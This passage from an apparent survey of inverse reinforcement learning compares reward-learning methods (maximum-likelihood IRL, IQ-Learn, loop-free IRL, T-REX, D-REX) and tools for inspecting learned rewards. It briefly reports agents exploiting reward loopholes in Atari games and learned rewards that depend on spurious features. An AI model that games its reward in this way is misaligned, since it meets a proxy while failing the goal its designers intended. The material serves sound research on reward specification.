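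Z ≈ (1/M) Σⱼ exp(R(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ),

where q(τ) is the probability that the policy takes trip τ. Dividing by q corrects for the policy's habits. If it takes one trip ten times as often as another, each occurrence of the common trip counts a tenth as much. The estimate is poor when the policy rarely takes the trips with high rewards, because a few rare samples then dominate the sum.

*Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem, Howell and colleagues, 2025) adapts this approach to demonstrations that arrive one at a time, such as when tracking an opponent's goals. The logarithm of Z prevents the calculation from splitting into one part per demonstration. The paper replaces it with an upper bound that does split, so the reward can be updated after each demonstration. The drawback is that the method optimises the bound instead of the original objective.

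Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), published by Ho and Ermon in 2016, replaces the probability model with two networks trained in turn against each other. A classifier learns to tell the expert's actions from the learner's, and the learner gets a reward for actions that the classifier labels as the expert's. If the learner eventually copies the expert perfectly, the classifier can't separate them and gives every action the same score, so the final score is useless as a reward.

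Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), from Fu, Luo and Levine (2018), tries to recover a usable reward from the same adversarial training. It splits the classifier's score into a reward and a potential-shaping term, γh(s′) − h(s). The second term is meant to absorb the shaping, so that the reward still works when the transition probabilities change. The paper's argument for this applies to rewards that depend only on the state.

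Adversarial training is often unstable because each network's target changes as the other network trains. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) add in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* that rewards learned this way usually fail on new tasks because they depend on the policy and environment used in training.

Their own method, maximum-likelihood IRL, looks for the reward whose policy makes the expert's recorded actions most probable, and it needs no classifier. In each round, the computer first estimates the return from each action under the current reward and shifts the policy towards the better actions. It then compares one expert run with one run of the new policy, and changes the reward to favour what the expert did more of.

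For a linear reward, this second step compares feature counts. If the worker's trip crosses 10 dry cells and the robot's crosses 4 dry and 2 wet ones, the difference is +6 for dry cells and −2 for wet ones. With a step size of 0.01, the penalty for a dry cell falls by 0.06 and the penalty for a wet cell rises by 0.02, so the robot's next attempt is a little more likely to avoid the water.

The reward may change faster than the policy can follow, so that the comparison uses a policy suited to an outdated reward. Zeng and colleagues address this by making the policy change faster than the reward. They prove that the number of rounds needed to reach an error ε grows like 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many rounds. The method reaches the best answer when the reward is linear, but when the reward is a neural network, the proof guarantees only a point where small changes to the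 reward bring no improvement.

That guarantee also assumes accurate estimates of the return, which the practical version of the algorithm doesn't have. In a later paper, *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers acknowledge this gap and prove that a modified version finds the best reward for certain very wide neural networks without exact estimates. Their bound on the number of steps grows as 1/ε⁸, where ε is the error, so halving the error could take 256 times as many.

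### What more work per update buys

Maximum-likelihood IRL treats the current policy as already the best one for the current reward. In *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Sevriukov, Barabanova and colleagues (2026) instead solve the inner problem as well as they can, then calculate how the best policy would shift if the reward changed slightly. This gives a more accurate direction for the next change to the reward.

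The calculation involves a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter of the policy, so a policy with 10,000 parameters would need 100 million entries. Sevriukov and colleagues show that they can estimate this matrix from the policy's own runs if the inner solution is exact and the policy is flexible enough. They also keep a compressed version, which for the same policy could be as small as 64 rows of 10,000 numbers, or 640,000 in total.

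They compared the methods on CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, and on a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard control problem. Each method had 24 hours. Rank correlation measures how well the learned reward ranks whole runs, with 1 being perfect.

| | Maximum-likelihood IRL | Full matrix | Compressed matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: seconds per reward update | 510 | 1,464 | 1,132 |
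| CartPole: return (expert 500) | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| CartPole: rank correlation | 0.892 | 0.901 | 0.870 |
| LQR: seconds per reward update | 54 | 1,038 | 996 to 1,317 |
| LQR: return (expert −23.2) | −25.4 | −36.8 | −28.6 |
| LQR: rank correlation | 0.908 | 0.953 | 0.972 |

On LQR, these rates allow about 1,600 reward updates a day with maximum-likelihood IRL and 83 with the full matrix. The slower methods ranked runs more accurately there, but policies trained on their rewards did somewhat worse. On CartPole, every method matched the expert's return. The compressed version predicted the expert's actions much better but had the lowest rank correlation. So the extra time can produce a more accurate reward, which matters to someone who has to vouch for it. But two small tasks are weak evidence, and some of the timings come from a single run.

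### One function for both reward and policy

IQ-Learn avoids alternating between a reward and a policy by learning a single function that contains both. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, use a "soft" version of the Q-function, the return from taking an action and behaving well afterwards. The soft version assumes that all actions follow the Boltzmann model with β = 1, so Q is enough to determine the policy. The value of a state is

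V(s) = ln Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)),

and the reward follows by subtraction:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)],

where E[V(s′)] is the average value of the next state. Every Q therefore corresponds to exactly one reward and one policy. The search over rewards, with a search over policies inside it, becomes a single search over Q. If Q can be any function, this search has only one peak, so it can't get stuck at a second-best answer.

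Garg and colleagues report that IQ-Learn outperformed earlier methods by three to seven times on Atari games while using a third of the interaction. On some tasks it learned from a single demonstration without any interaction. In games and other tasks with a limited set of actions, it needs no separate policy. With continuous actions, such as joint movements, the sum over actions is hard to compute, so the method trains a separate policy.

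The weak point is the subtraction of the average next value from Q, because an error in estimating where a move leads becomes an error in the reward. Suppose a move has a Q of −5 and leads to a dry cell worth −4. Ignoring discounting, the reward for the move is −1. Now suppose we wrongly estimate from the data that the robot slides into a wet cell worth −8 a quarter of the time. The average next value becomes −5, and the same Q gives a reward of 0, so an error about how slippery the floor is has removed the penalty for the move.

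For this reason, Zeng and colleagues argue that IQ-Learn's rewards are poorly suited to new environments. They add that the learned Q only approximately satisfies the equation that links it to a reward. Swamy and colleagues find the approach wasteful because the computer has to learn how the environment works as part of Q, then remove that information to get the reward. Garg and colleagues found a high correlation between their learned rewards and the true ones, but a correlation in the training environment doesn't show whether the reward will transfer.

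### Removing the loop

For some simple systems, IRL doesn't require solving the task repeatedly. In *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty*, Nguyen and Dao (2026) study systems in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the control input, and the cost is a quadratic function of both. They estimate the expert's control rule directly from recordings. Once the rule is known, the conditions for it to be optimal are linear in the unknown cost, so a standard solver can find a cost that fits the rule in one calculation. Many costs usually fit, as elsewhere in IRL, and the method doesn't extend to tasks without this structure.

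*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) removes the loop for more complicated robot tasks. The method begins with a diffusion policy, a neural network that learns to imitate the expert by removing random noise that has been added to the expert's actions. In doing so, the network learns which way to adjust a slightly wrong action to make it more like the expert's.

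Those directions contain information about the reward. Under the Boltzmann model,

ln P(a | s) = βQ(s,a) − ln Σ_b exp(βQ(s,b)).

The last term is the same for every action, so if the action changes slightly, ln P(a | s) changes β times as much as Q(s,a). The diffusion policy therefore gives the slope of Q around the expert's actions without trial and error. This works only for actions that vary smoothly, such as a steering angle, not for a choice between four moves.

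The method then goes through three stages, each of which runs once:

1. The computer fits a Q-function to the slopes. It also requires the expert's action to score higher than nearby actions by a set margin. From Q it calculates the value V of each state.
2. The slopes show how Q changes between actions but leave an unknown constant b(s) in every state. The computer chooses these constants to keep the implied rewards small along the recorded steps, and to make Q zero in states where the task ends.
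3. It calculates the reward for each recorded step as Q(s,a) − γV(s′) and trains a network to reproduce these numbers.

The second stage has to make a choice that the demonstrations don't determine. Adding b(s) to both Q and V changes the reward by b(s) − γb(s′), which is potential shaping with Φ = −b. Preferring small rewards is a convention, and nothing in the demonstrations shows that the true reward follows it. Even so, leaving the stage out made the results worse on every task Chen and colleagues tried.

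They compared the method with eight others on six tasks. These are the results for some of the methods. The correlation is between the learned and true rewards, averaged over all six tasks.

| Method | Hours, small maze | Hours, kitchen robot | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | 1.38 | 9.55 | 0.66 |
| DRAIL (GAIL with a diffusion model as classifier) | 1.70 | 3.33 | 0.63 |
| Maximum-likelihood IRL | 9.76 | 18.42 | 0.69 |
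| IQ-Learn | 6.88 | 13.72 | 0.53 |
| Loop-free IRL, including the diffusion policy | 0.43 | 1.87 | 0.77 |

Chen and colleagues report a speedup of two to three times over the fastest rival, though the hours they list give between 1.7 and 3.2 times, depending on the task. The speedup is larger for an engineer who already has a trained diffusion policy, up to almost five times in the small maze.

Among the older methods in the table, maximum-likelihood IRL and IQ-Learn took much longer than AIRL, which is surprising because their designers wanted to avoid the long computation in the inner loop. However, Chen and colleagues gave every method the same number of steps, so the hours don't show how long each one needs to reach a given quality. The correlations also call for some caution, because potential shaping can lower a correlation without changing the best policy.

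Loop-free IRL depends heavily on good coverage by the demonstrations, because it learns only from the area around the expert's actions. The researchers used 2,000 demonstrations for each maze, and results got worse when they kept only a half or a quarter of them. Results are also sensitive to the margin used in the first stage. In the small maze, a policy trained on the learned reward succeeded 98% of the time with a margin of 1, but 57% with 0.5 and 61% with 2. In the two larger mazes, the success rates with a margin of 1 were only 39% and 31%.

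The method also needs a reference policy, which is an assumption about how someone would act with no preferences, and recorded runs of that behaviour. Replacing a uniformly random reference policy with another one lowered the return from 285 to 208 on a simulated swimming task and raised it from 3,414 to 3,868 on a hopping task. Once the runs are recorded, training needs no simulator. But it produces a reward and not a policy, so anyone who wants a working robot still has to solve one reinforcement learning problem afterwards.

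Each of these methods returns a single reward, but Brown's safety analysis requires a posterior over rewards. Running even the loop-free method 10,000 times on the small maze would take 4,300 hours, or about six months. Chan and van der Schaar (2021) avoid the repetition by fitting an approximate posterior directly. Brown uses ranked demonstrations, because a computer can check whether a reward ranks two of them correctly without computing a policy.

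## Learning from ranked demonstrations

A recording of a trip leaves out the worker's opinion of how it went. The warehouse company could ask the worker to rank a dozen trips from worst to best, including the ones where the robot got lost or clipped a puddle. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX), an IRL method that learns from such rankings. It looks for a reward function that gives higher-ranked trips a higher total reward than lower-ranked ones.

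### Comparing recordings in pairs

T-REX trains a neural network that takes in a state and returns a reward. The computer applies the network to every state in a recording and adds up the results to get a predicted total. If someone preferred recording B to recording A, the model gives that preference the probability

P(B over A) = exp(R(B)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))),

where R(A) and R(B) are the predicted totals. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is −ln P, added up over all the ranked pairs. This is the Boltzmann model with β = 1, applied to a choice between two recordings instead of a choice between actions.

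Suppose the worker prefers a trip across 10 dry cells to one across 4 dry and 2 wet cells, and the model's current guess is a penalty of d = 0.3 per dry cell and w = 0.7 per wet cell. The predicted totals are −3.0 and −2.6, so the model gives the worker's preference a probability of 40%, and the loss is 0.91. With d = 0.2 and w = 0.8, the totals become −2.0 and −2.4, the probability rises to 60%, and the loss falls to 0.51.

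T-REX learns the reward only by comparing existing trips. This doesn't involve a policy, so there is no inner loop. T-REX needs no transition probabilities or simulator while it learns the reward, and it never needs a record of the demonstrator's actions. The company runs reinforcement learning once, after the reward is finished.

Twelve ranked demonstrations make 66 pairs, too few to train a network that takes video game screens as input. Brown and colleagues therefore cut snippets from the demonstrations and labelled each pair of snippets by which full demonstration ranked higher. Twelve demonstrations can supply thousands of pairs this way, though some labels are wrong because a poor demonstration can contain a good stretch. For most of the video games, they also required the snippet from the better demonstration to start no earlier than the snippet from the worse one, which favours rewards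 that rise as the game progresses.

Christiano and colleagues had already trained rewards on pairwise comparisons in 2017, but people had to supply thousands of comparisons while the policy was training. T-REX needs no human input once training starts.

### Doing better than the demonstrator

Most IRL methods search for a reward that makes the demonstrator seem nearly optimal, so a policy trained on that reward tends to perform about as well as the demonstrator. Suppose the company has only three clumsy trips, which crossed 20 dry cells, 24 dry cells, and 10 dry cells plus 1 wet one. A policy that matched their average feature counts would cross an average of 18 dry cells and one third of a wet cell per trip.

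Now the worker says that the 20-cell trip was the best of the three. It beat the 24-cell trip, so each dry cell must carry a penalty, d. It also beat the trip through the puddle, so 20d is less than 10d + w, and the puddle's penalty, w, must be more than 10d. Under any such reward, reinforcement learning finds the route of 10 dry cells, which nobody demonstrated.

The ranking also shows whether to take the detour at the second site, where it is better only if w exceeds 10d. Perfect trips at the first site could not show this, because a perfect worker never demonstrates how two bad routes compare. But the ranking was informative about water only because at least one of the three clumsy trips happened to enter it.

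Brown's dissertation gives a condition under which the learner is certain to beat the demonstrator. Let e be the largest error in the learned reward in any state, and let c be the largest difference in any expected feature count between the learned policy and the truly best one. For linear rewards, the learner does better whenever

best possible return − demonstrator's return > c + 2e/(1−γ).

With γ = 0.9, e = 0.05 and c = 0.5, the right-hand side is 1.5, so the learner beats any demonstrator who falls more than 1.5 short of the best possible return. At γ = 0.99, with the same e and c, the shortfall must exceed 10.5. Poor demonstrators are therefore easier to beat, and small errors in the reward matter more in long tasks. An engineer can't check the condition, because e and c depend on the true reward.

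Rankings should also make the reward more accurate. In an example that Brown adapts from Castro, Li and Zhang, an agent can move to one of three states. An optimal demonstration shows which state is best, but the reward learned from it can be the same for the other two, even if one is far worse. If the environment then changes so that the agent can't reach the best state, it has no reason to avoid the worst one. Ranking three demonstrations, one for each state, removes this tie.

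When the reward is linear, each ranked pair rules out all the weights that would reverse it. Brown proves that the set of rewards compatible with a complete ranking of every policy is no larger than the set compatible with the best policy alone. This comparison favors rankings because a complete ranking includes the best policy, which a ranking of a dozen failures does not.

Brown also calculates that each random comparison removes half of the remaining wrong rewards, so seven comparisons would remove 99% of them. This assumes that all wrong rewards are equally easy to rule out, but a reward close to the true one agrees with it on almost every comparison. With two weights and comparisons in random directions, the average share of wrong rewards left after k comparisons is 1/(k+1), so removing 99% takes 99 comparisons. Someone who chose each comparison to halve the remaining rewards could still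 do it in seven, as with the floor layouts earlier.

### The Atari and robot experiments

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games with 12 demonstrations of each. The demonstrations came from a reinforcement learning program at different stages of its training, and the researchers ranked them by their true scores. The reward network received only the screen images, with the score and the number of lives hidden.

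In seven of the eight games, T-REX beat the best demonstration, GAIL and behavioural cloning from observation, which copies a demonstrator without a record of the actions. The cloning method did worse than the average demonstration in every game. GAIL beat the average demonstration in only one game, although it had the recorded actions and better demonstrations.

The researchers then repeated the test with rankings from people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Workers watched two of the computer's demonstrations side by side and chose the better one, and the majority of six votes decided each pair.

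| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, human ranking | Pairs that people ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 3 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

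With human rankings, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five games. It failed in Enduro, a racing game, probably because the workers' accuracy there was close to chance. Yet in Beam Rider it did as well with 63% accuracy as with a perfect ranking, so the share of correctly ordered pairs is a poor predictor of performance. In a separate test on a simulated hopping robot, T-REX tolerated up to about 15% of pairs in the wrong order.

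These 2019 results look better than they are, partly because the demonstrators were so weak. T-REX still lost at Pong. In Seaquest it scored 747, while a demonstration that Ibarz and colleagues had used a year earlier scored about 101,000. Each T-REX score is also the best of three training runs. Picking the best run requires the true score, which someone who needs IRL doesn't have.

Ibarz and colleagues' method combined demonstrations with 3,400 comparisons. T-REX used at most 66 comparisons, and its demonstrations were on average 38 times worse, but it scored higher in three of the seven games on which both were tested.

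The huge Q*bert score is weak evidence that the learned reward was right. Brown and colleagues found that predicted and true scores matched poorly in that game. The policy had learned a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board, which happened to earn points but appeared in none of the demonstrations.

They also tried T-REX on recordings of novice human players in five games, ranked by true score. It beat the best human in three, including Video Pinball, where it scored 20,000 against 4,210. It failed in Ms Pacman and scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge. Like Hero, these games involve finding a way through a maze while pursuing several objectives. *SPLASH! Sample-efficient Preference-based inverse reinforcement learning for Long-horizon Adversarial tasks* (2025) suggests that T-REX struggles in long games because their sections are hard to compare. For example, a snippet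 from the first room may have little in common with one from the tenth.

The researchers measured the simulated robots' performance by distance travelled. They added the usual small penalty for effort to the learned reward, after checking that the penalty alone did not make the robots walk. These results are for the best set of demonstrations each robot received. They include a test, explained below, in which the demonstrations were ranked by time order.

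| Robot | Demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, time order | Policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 | 199.1 |
| Hopper | 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 15.9 |
| Ant | 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 182.2 |

Even when trained on worse demonstrations, the simulated robots HalfCheetah and Hopper travelled further than the best demonstration. The reward learned for the Ant robot matched the true reward less closely, and adding more demonstrations did not fix this.

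### Rankings without a human ranker

Ranking recordings takes less work than giving perfect demonstrations, but a company with old recordings may have nobody to rank them. If the demonstrator was learning the task, the dates of the recordings can provide a ranking. For example, a new worker's trips in the second week are probably better than those in the first.

Brown motivates this idea with algebra. Many learning programs estimate the return from each action and adjust the estimate after every reward. An observer who saw the estimates before and after an adjustment could work out the reward that caused it. Observers normally see only behaviour, but it still changes in response to the reward. People in user studies often practise before the real demonstrations, and Brown argues that researchers should keep the practice runs because they contain information about failures.

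In the robot tests, time order worked about as well as the true ranking for HalfCheetah and less well for Hopper. The learner was a program trained on one fixed reward throughout. If a worker got faster by starting to cut through puddles, the company's time-ordered ranking would favour wet cells.

When the recordings have no useful dates, the computer can generate worse behaviour itself. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) calls this method Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX). The computer clones the demonstrator's behaviour, then runs the cloned policy with several values of ε, the probability of taking a random action. It ranks runs with less noise as better and gives this ranking to T-REX. Features that become more common as the noise grows are probably bad, and those that become less common are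 probably good.

All of this depends on noise making the behaviour worse. Suppose the cloned policy picks the best of four moves with probability p, whatever the state. With noise, the probability of a mistake is

(1 − p)(1 − ε) + ¾ε.

For p = 0.7, the expected share of mistakes rises from 30% without noise to 52.5% at ε = 0.5 and 75% when every move is random. For p = 0.2, it falls from 80% to 75%, so the ranking is reversed. The demonstrator therefore has to be better than random. The formula also counts every mistake equally, however much return it loses. Brown and colleagues add a bound on how much return the noisy policy can lose, which grows with ε, but a growing upper limit doesn't prove that the loss itself grows. Their experiments are stronger evidence, because performance fell almost steadily as noise increased in the tasks they tried.

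The D-REX experiments used ten demonstrations for each of seven Atari games, one for each of two simulated robots, and 100 generated noisy runs per task. D-REX beat the best demonstration in every task except Pong. In Beam Rider, it scored 7,220 against 2,216. The policy's worst run also beat the demonstrator's worst in six of the seven games. As with T-REX, these results come from the best of three training runs. In Q*bert, the policy again exploited a loophole, this time one players already knew about.

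Many Atari games reward survival, so the researchers also trained a policy that got +1 for every step, with no demonstrations. It beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, which suggests that some of D-REX's advantage there could come from learning to stay alive. D-REX still scored higher than this policy in six of the seven games. The constant reward failed completely in Enduro and Seaquest, where a player can survive indefinitely by doing nothing.

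D-REX also needed some human help on Atari, because the trained policy sometimes stayed at the start screen collecting small rewards. The researchers fixed this by adding four recordings of a player doing nothing and ranking them last. This ranking is sensible in a video game, but doing nothing may be the best option for a robot next to a hospital bed.

### What came after

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) object in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* that D-REX uses the order of the noise levels but ignores their size. With three runs, D-REX's loss is lowest when the middle run's predicted total reward is halfway between the other two. D-REX therefore predicts the same totals for noise levels of 0%, 1% and 100% as for 0%, 50% and 100%, although 1% noise hardly matters.

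In ten simulated tasks, they found that performance follows an S-shaped curve as noise increases. Their method fits such a curve and trains the reward to reproduce it. On three simulated robots, the learned rewards had an average correlation of about 0.95 with the true ones, compared with about 0.75 for D-REX. They also taught a real robot a table tennis stroke that returned the ball 32% faster than the user's demonstration. To estimate the curve, however, the method first runs AIRL, so reward learning again requires policy training, which T-REX had avoided.

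Random actions also have limits as examples of bad behaviour. *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (2021) points out that a robot walking backwards can score lower than one moving at random, so adding noise may never produce the worst behaviour. *Imitating the Imperfect* (November 2026) argues that in complex tasks, performance may not fall steadily as noise increases. It also raises a problem with T-REX and D-REX, which both fix the reward before training the policy. The policy may then reach states unlike any in the demonstrations.

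Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that rewards learned from preferences can depend on features that merely accompany good behaviour. If the worker's better trips all happened in the morning, for example, a network that reads camera images could learn to reward sunlight. A policy trained on such a reward earns a high predicted reward but a low true one. Irrelevant features, errors in the preferences and missing information about the state all made the problem worse.

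The pairwise loss is still in use. *TROFI* (2025) uses it to attach rewards to stored recordings so that a policy can be trained on them. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) applies comparisons on a far larger scale, with over a million recordings from people and 21 kinds of robot. It ranks the recordings without asking anyone to compare them. A successful attempt ranks above a failed one, a recording of the right task ranks above one of a different task, and a normal recording ranks above one that runs partly backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work. *Robometer* also trains the model to estimate how much of the task is complete.

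Liang and colleagues report that policies trained with Robometer succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those using the best alternative. Because the reward is meant to work on new tasks, a company might not need to collect its own demonstrations. But the reward is even harder to interpret than T-REX's, because it comes from a vision-language model with about 4 billion parameters.

A correct ranking is also little evidence of how far to trust the reward. Two networks can put the same 12 trips in the right order and disagree about a route that nobody has driven. For the simulated robots, Brown and colleagues trained five networks on different random pairs, but they averaged the outputs, which hides any disagreement. Heat maps of the screen areas that affect an Atari reward give some clues to what the network has learned, but they don't measure confidence. Brown later developed Bayesian REX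 to do that, using the same comparisons to produce a posterior distribution over rewards.

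## Inspecting a learned reward for mistakes

Once the warehouse company has a reward that ranks its recordings correctly, it can look for mistakes in the reward before training a robot on it. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) argues that this should be easier than checking the robot's policy, because goals are simpler than the means of reaching them. The paper borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. A visitor whom a local driver is taking to the airport in an unfamiliar city can't predict which way the driver will turn at each junction, but can predict that they will arrive at the airport.

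Michaud and colleagues expect this advantage to grow, because policies will become more complicated as machines become more capable, while human goals will stay about as complicated as they are now. Inspecting the reward also helps locate a fault. If a robot drives badly, watching it doesn't show whether its reward is wrong or the reinforcement learning failed to find a good policy for a correct reward.

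Research on explaining reinforcement learning has concentrated on behaviour. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) sorts more than 250 papers published up to 2024 by whether they explain a policy, a sequence of steps or a single action. The survey has no category for explaining the reward function.

### Heat maps and hand-made inputs

A neural network that calculates rewards from camera images combines the brightness of thousands of pixels into one number. None of its weights is labelled "wet cell", and a pixel that shows water in one image may show a shelf in the next. An engineer therefore learns about such a reward mainly by changing the input and seeing how the output changes.

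Michaud and colleagues inspected a learned reward in three ways. A gradient map shows how much the reward would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. An occlusion map shows how much blurring one region of the image changes the reward, which works better when the important objects cover many pixels. The researchers used these maps to guess what the network was calculating, then tested the guess with hand-made inputs, including situations that would never normally occur.

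In the first experiment, an agent moved around a grid of 11 by 11 pixels and earned a reward of 1 for covering a goal block, which appeared in the top left or bottom right corner. The network received one image from before each move and one from after. Because the agent hides the goal when it arrives, the network should calculate the reward by finding the goal in the first image and checking whether the agent is on that spot in the second.

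The gradient map showed that the first image had almost no effect on the reward. The researchers guessed that the network had learned a shortcut, giving 0 if a goal block was visible in the second image and 1 if none was, and they confirmed this with hand-made inputs.

| Hand-made situation | Correct reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | About 1 |
| Two goal blocks, with the agent covering one | 1 | About 0 |
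| Many goal blocks | 1 | Large and negative |

Yet a policy trained on this wrong reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, even in a grid with goals in both corners. There, the network gave a slightly negative reward while both goals were visible and about 0 once the agent covered one, so reaching a goal was still the best option. Michaud and colleagues point out that the shortcut would fail completely if the grid contained an object that made the goals disappear, because the agent would go straight to that object and get no true reward.

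They also examined rewards for two Atari games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the occlusion map highlighted the ball. In Seaquest, a submarine game, it highlighted the score display. Seaquest updates the score at the same time as the reward, so the network only had to detect that the digits had changed. Breakout updates the score one step later, so the network couldn't use it to predict the reward. When they removed the score from the screen, the Seaquest reward became much noisier and the Breakout reward stayed the same.

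| Game | Score display | Return, policy trained on true reward | Return, policy trained on learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Visible | 360 | 142 | 39% |
| Breakout | Removed | 259 | 90 | 35% |
| Seaquest | Visible | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

In both games, the learned rewards produced much worse policies than the true rewards. Relative to the true reward, the Seaquest reward did better than the Breakout reward. Someone who had seen the maps would have expected the opposite once the score disappeared, because the Breakout reward depended sensibly on the ball. With only two games this could be chance, but it is a reason not to judge a reward by its map alone.

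The researchers trained each network directly on the true reward for every move in an expert's runs, rather than using IRL to infer a reward from human behaviour. Direct training should give more accurate results. The experiments therefore test the inspection tools but don't measure how often IRL makes such mistakes.

Brown made heat maps of rewards that T-REX, an IRL method, learned from ranked Atari demonstrations. To make them, Brown covered each three-by-three-pixel patch of the screen with the background colour and measured the change in reward. Brown also found the screens with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. In Beam Rider, the highest-rated screen showed the player destroying an enemy ship, and the lowest showed the player's ship being hit. In Space Invaders, the highest-rated screen showed every alien destroyed, which had never happened in the demonstrations.

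Other maps were less helpful. In Q*bert, the map highlighted various parts of the staircase, and Brown could not attach a clear meaning to them. The highest-rated screen in Hero was also hard to interpret. In Pong, the map highlighted the ball and paddles, as one would hope. It didn't reveal that the reward favoured long games that neither side clearly won, because a heat map shows only which parts of the screen affect the reward.

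### Simplifying a reward before looking at it

Potential shaping can also make a map misleading, because the shaping terms cancel only over a whole trip and a map covers one move at a time. Suppose the potential is 10 when a lamp by the loading bay is on and 0 when it is off. Ignoring discounting, shaping raises the reward by 10 when the lamp comes on and lowers it by 10 when the lamp goes off. A map of either moment would highlight the lamp, although the lamp has no effect on the best route.

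Michaud and colleagues see this as a general weakness of tools designed for other kinds of neural network, because those tools treat every change in output as equally important. Doubling every reward changes all the outputs but doesn't affect the robot's decisions. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may change the outputs only slightly, but it can send the robot to the wrong place.

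Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, therefore simplify the reward before displaying it. Their program searches for the simplest reward that differs from the learned one only by potential shaping. One measure of simplicity is the average size of the rewards, ignoring their signs, since a person can skip any move whose reward is close to zero. The other is the average change from one reward to the next, since a smooth trend is easier to follow. The method needs only the outputs of the learned reward, so it works on any kind of network.

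In the shaped warehouse reward from earlier, stepping from a dry cell into a wet one gave +1 and stepping back out gave −6, which add up to 7 if we ignore their signs. If the program raises the potential of all wet cells by x, the rewards become 1 + x and −6 − x, and their sizes add up to 5, the minimum, for any x from −6 to −1. All of these versions remove the misleading bonus for entering a puddle. One is the original reward, with −4 for entering and −1 for leaving, but another has 0 for entering and −5 for leaving. The simplified reward is therefore harder to misread, but its numbers are still partly arbitrary.

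Jenner and Gleave first disguised simple rewards on a 10-by-10 grid with several kinds of shaping, including random shaping. Their method recovered something close to the original each time. They then tried it on rewards learned from simulated data. AIRL had learned some of these from expert runs, and another method had learned the others from comparisons. Simplifying the rewards learned from comparisons made the goal somewhat easier to spot, but these rewards were still hard to understand. AIRL's rewards were even further from the true ones, although its designers had intended it to separate the reward from the shaping.

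The results were better in a task where a car has to climb a hill, with rewards learned from comparisons becoming much simpler, though still noisy. Jenner and Gleave judged all these results by looking at plots and did not measure whether other people understood the rewards better. They think the remaining noise is probably real error, because the method produced clean plots when shaping was the only problem. If so, a reward that stays unreadable after simplification is probably a bad one.

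Simplifying a reward by shaping can make the best policy easier or harder for reinforcement learning to find, so a robot trained on the original reward may behave differently from one trained on the simplified version.

### Comparing a trip with an alternative

Comparing longer stretches of behaviour also reduces the effect of shaping. If two stretches start in the same state and have the same number of steps, most of the shaping terms cancel. Without discounting, only the difference in potential between their final states remains.

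Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, explain a learned reward by showing users pairs of runs. They take part of a run by a policy trained on the reward, generate an alternative that starts at the same point, and show the user the average reward of each. If six steps around a puddle average −1 and six steps partly through it average −2, the user can guess that the reward penalises water. A search program picks the pairs by six criteria, including how much their rewards differ and how closely the runs resemble each other. The most thorough search took about 15 seconds per pair.

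The researchers tested this on a reward that AIRL had learned from 1,000 expert runs in a simulated burning building, where the agent rescues people and fights the fire. They used a neural network as a stand-in for a human user. It was trained on 800 pairs, described by 46 features the researchers had chosen, and then predicted the rewards of new trips. The correlation between its predictions and the actual rewards was at most 0.60, so the predictions accounted for at most 36% of the variation.

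The reward itself may be part of the difficulty, because it often gave different values to situations that looked alike. The test is also a poor guide to what would help a person. Keeping the trips short made little difference to the network, but it might matter more to people, who can keep track of only a few things at once. Wehner and colleagues left a study with human users for later work.

### Accurate rewards that cause bad behaviour

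Tien and colleagues showed that it can be misleading to count how many new comparisons a learned reward gets right instead of inspecting the reward. They studied three simulated tasks: moving an arm to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon and scratching a patient's itch. For each task, they trained a reward on 52,326 comparisons generated from a known true reward.

| Task | New comparisons ranked correctly | Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | Success rate, policy trained on true reward |
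|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

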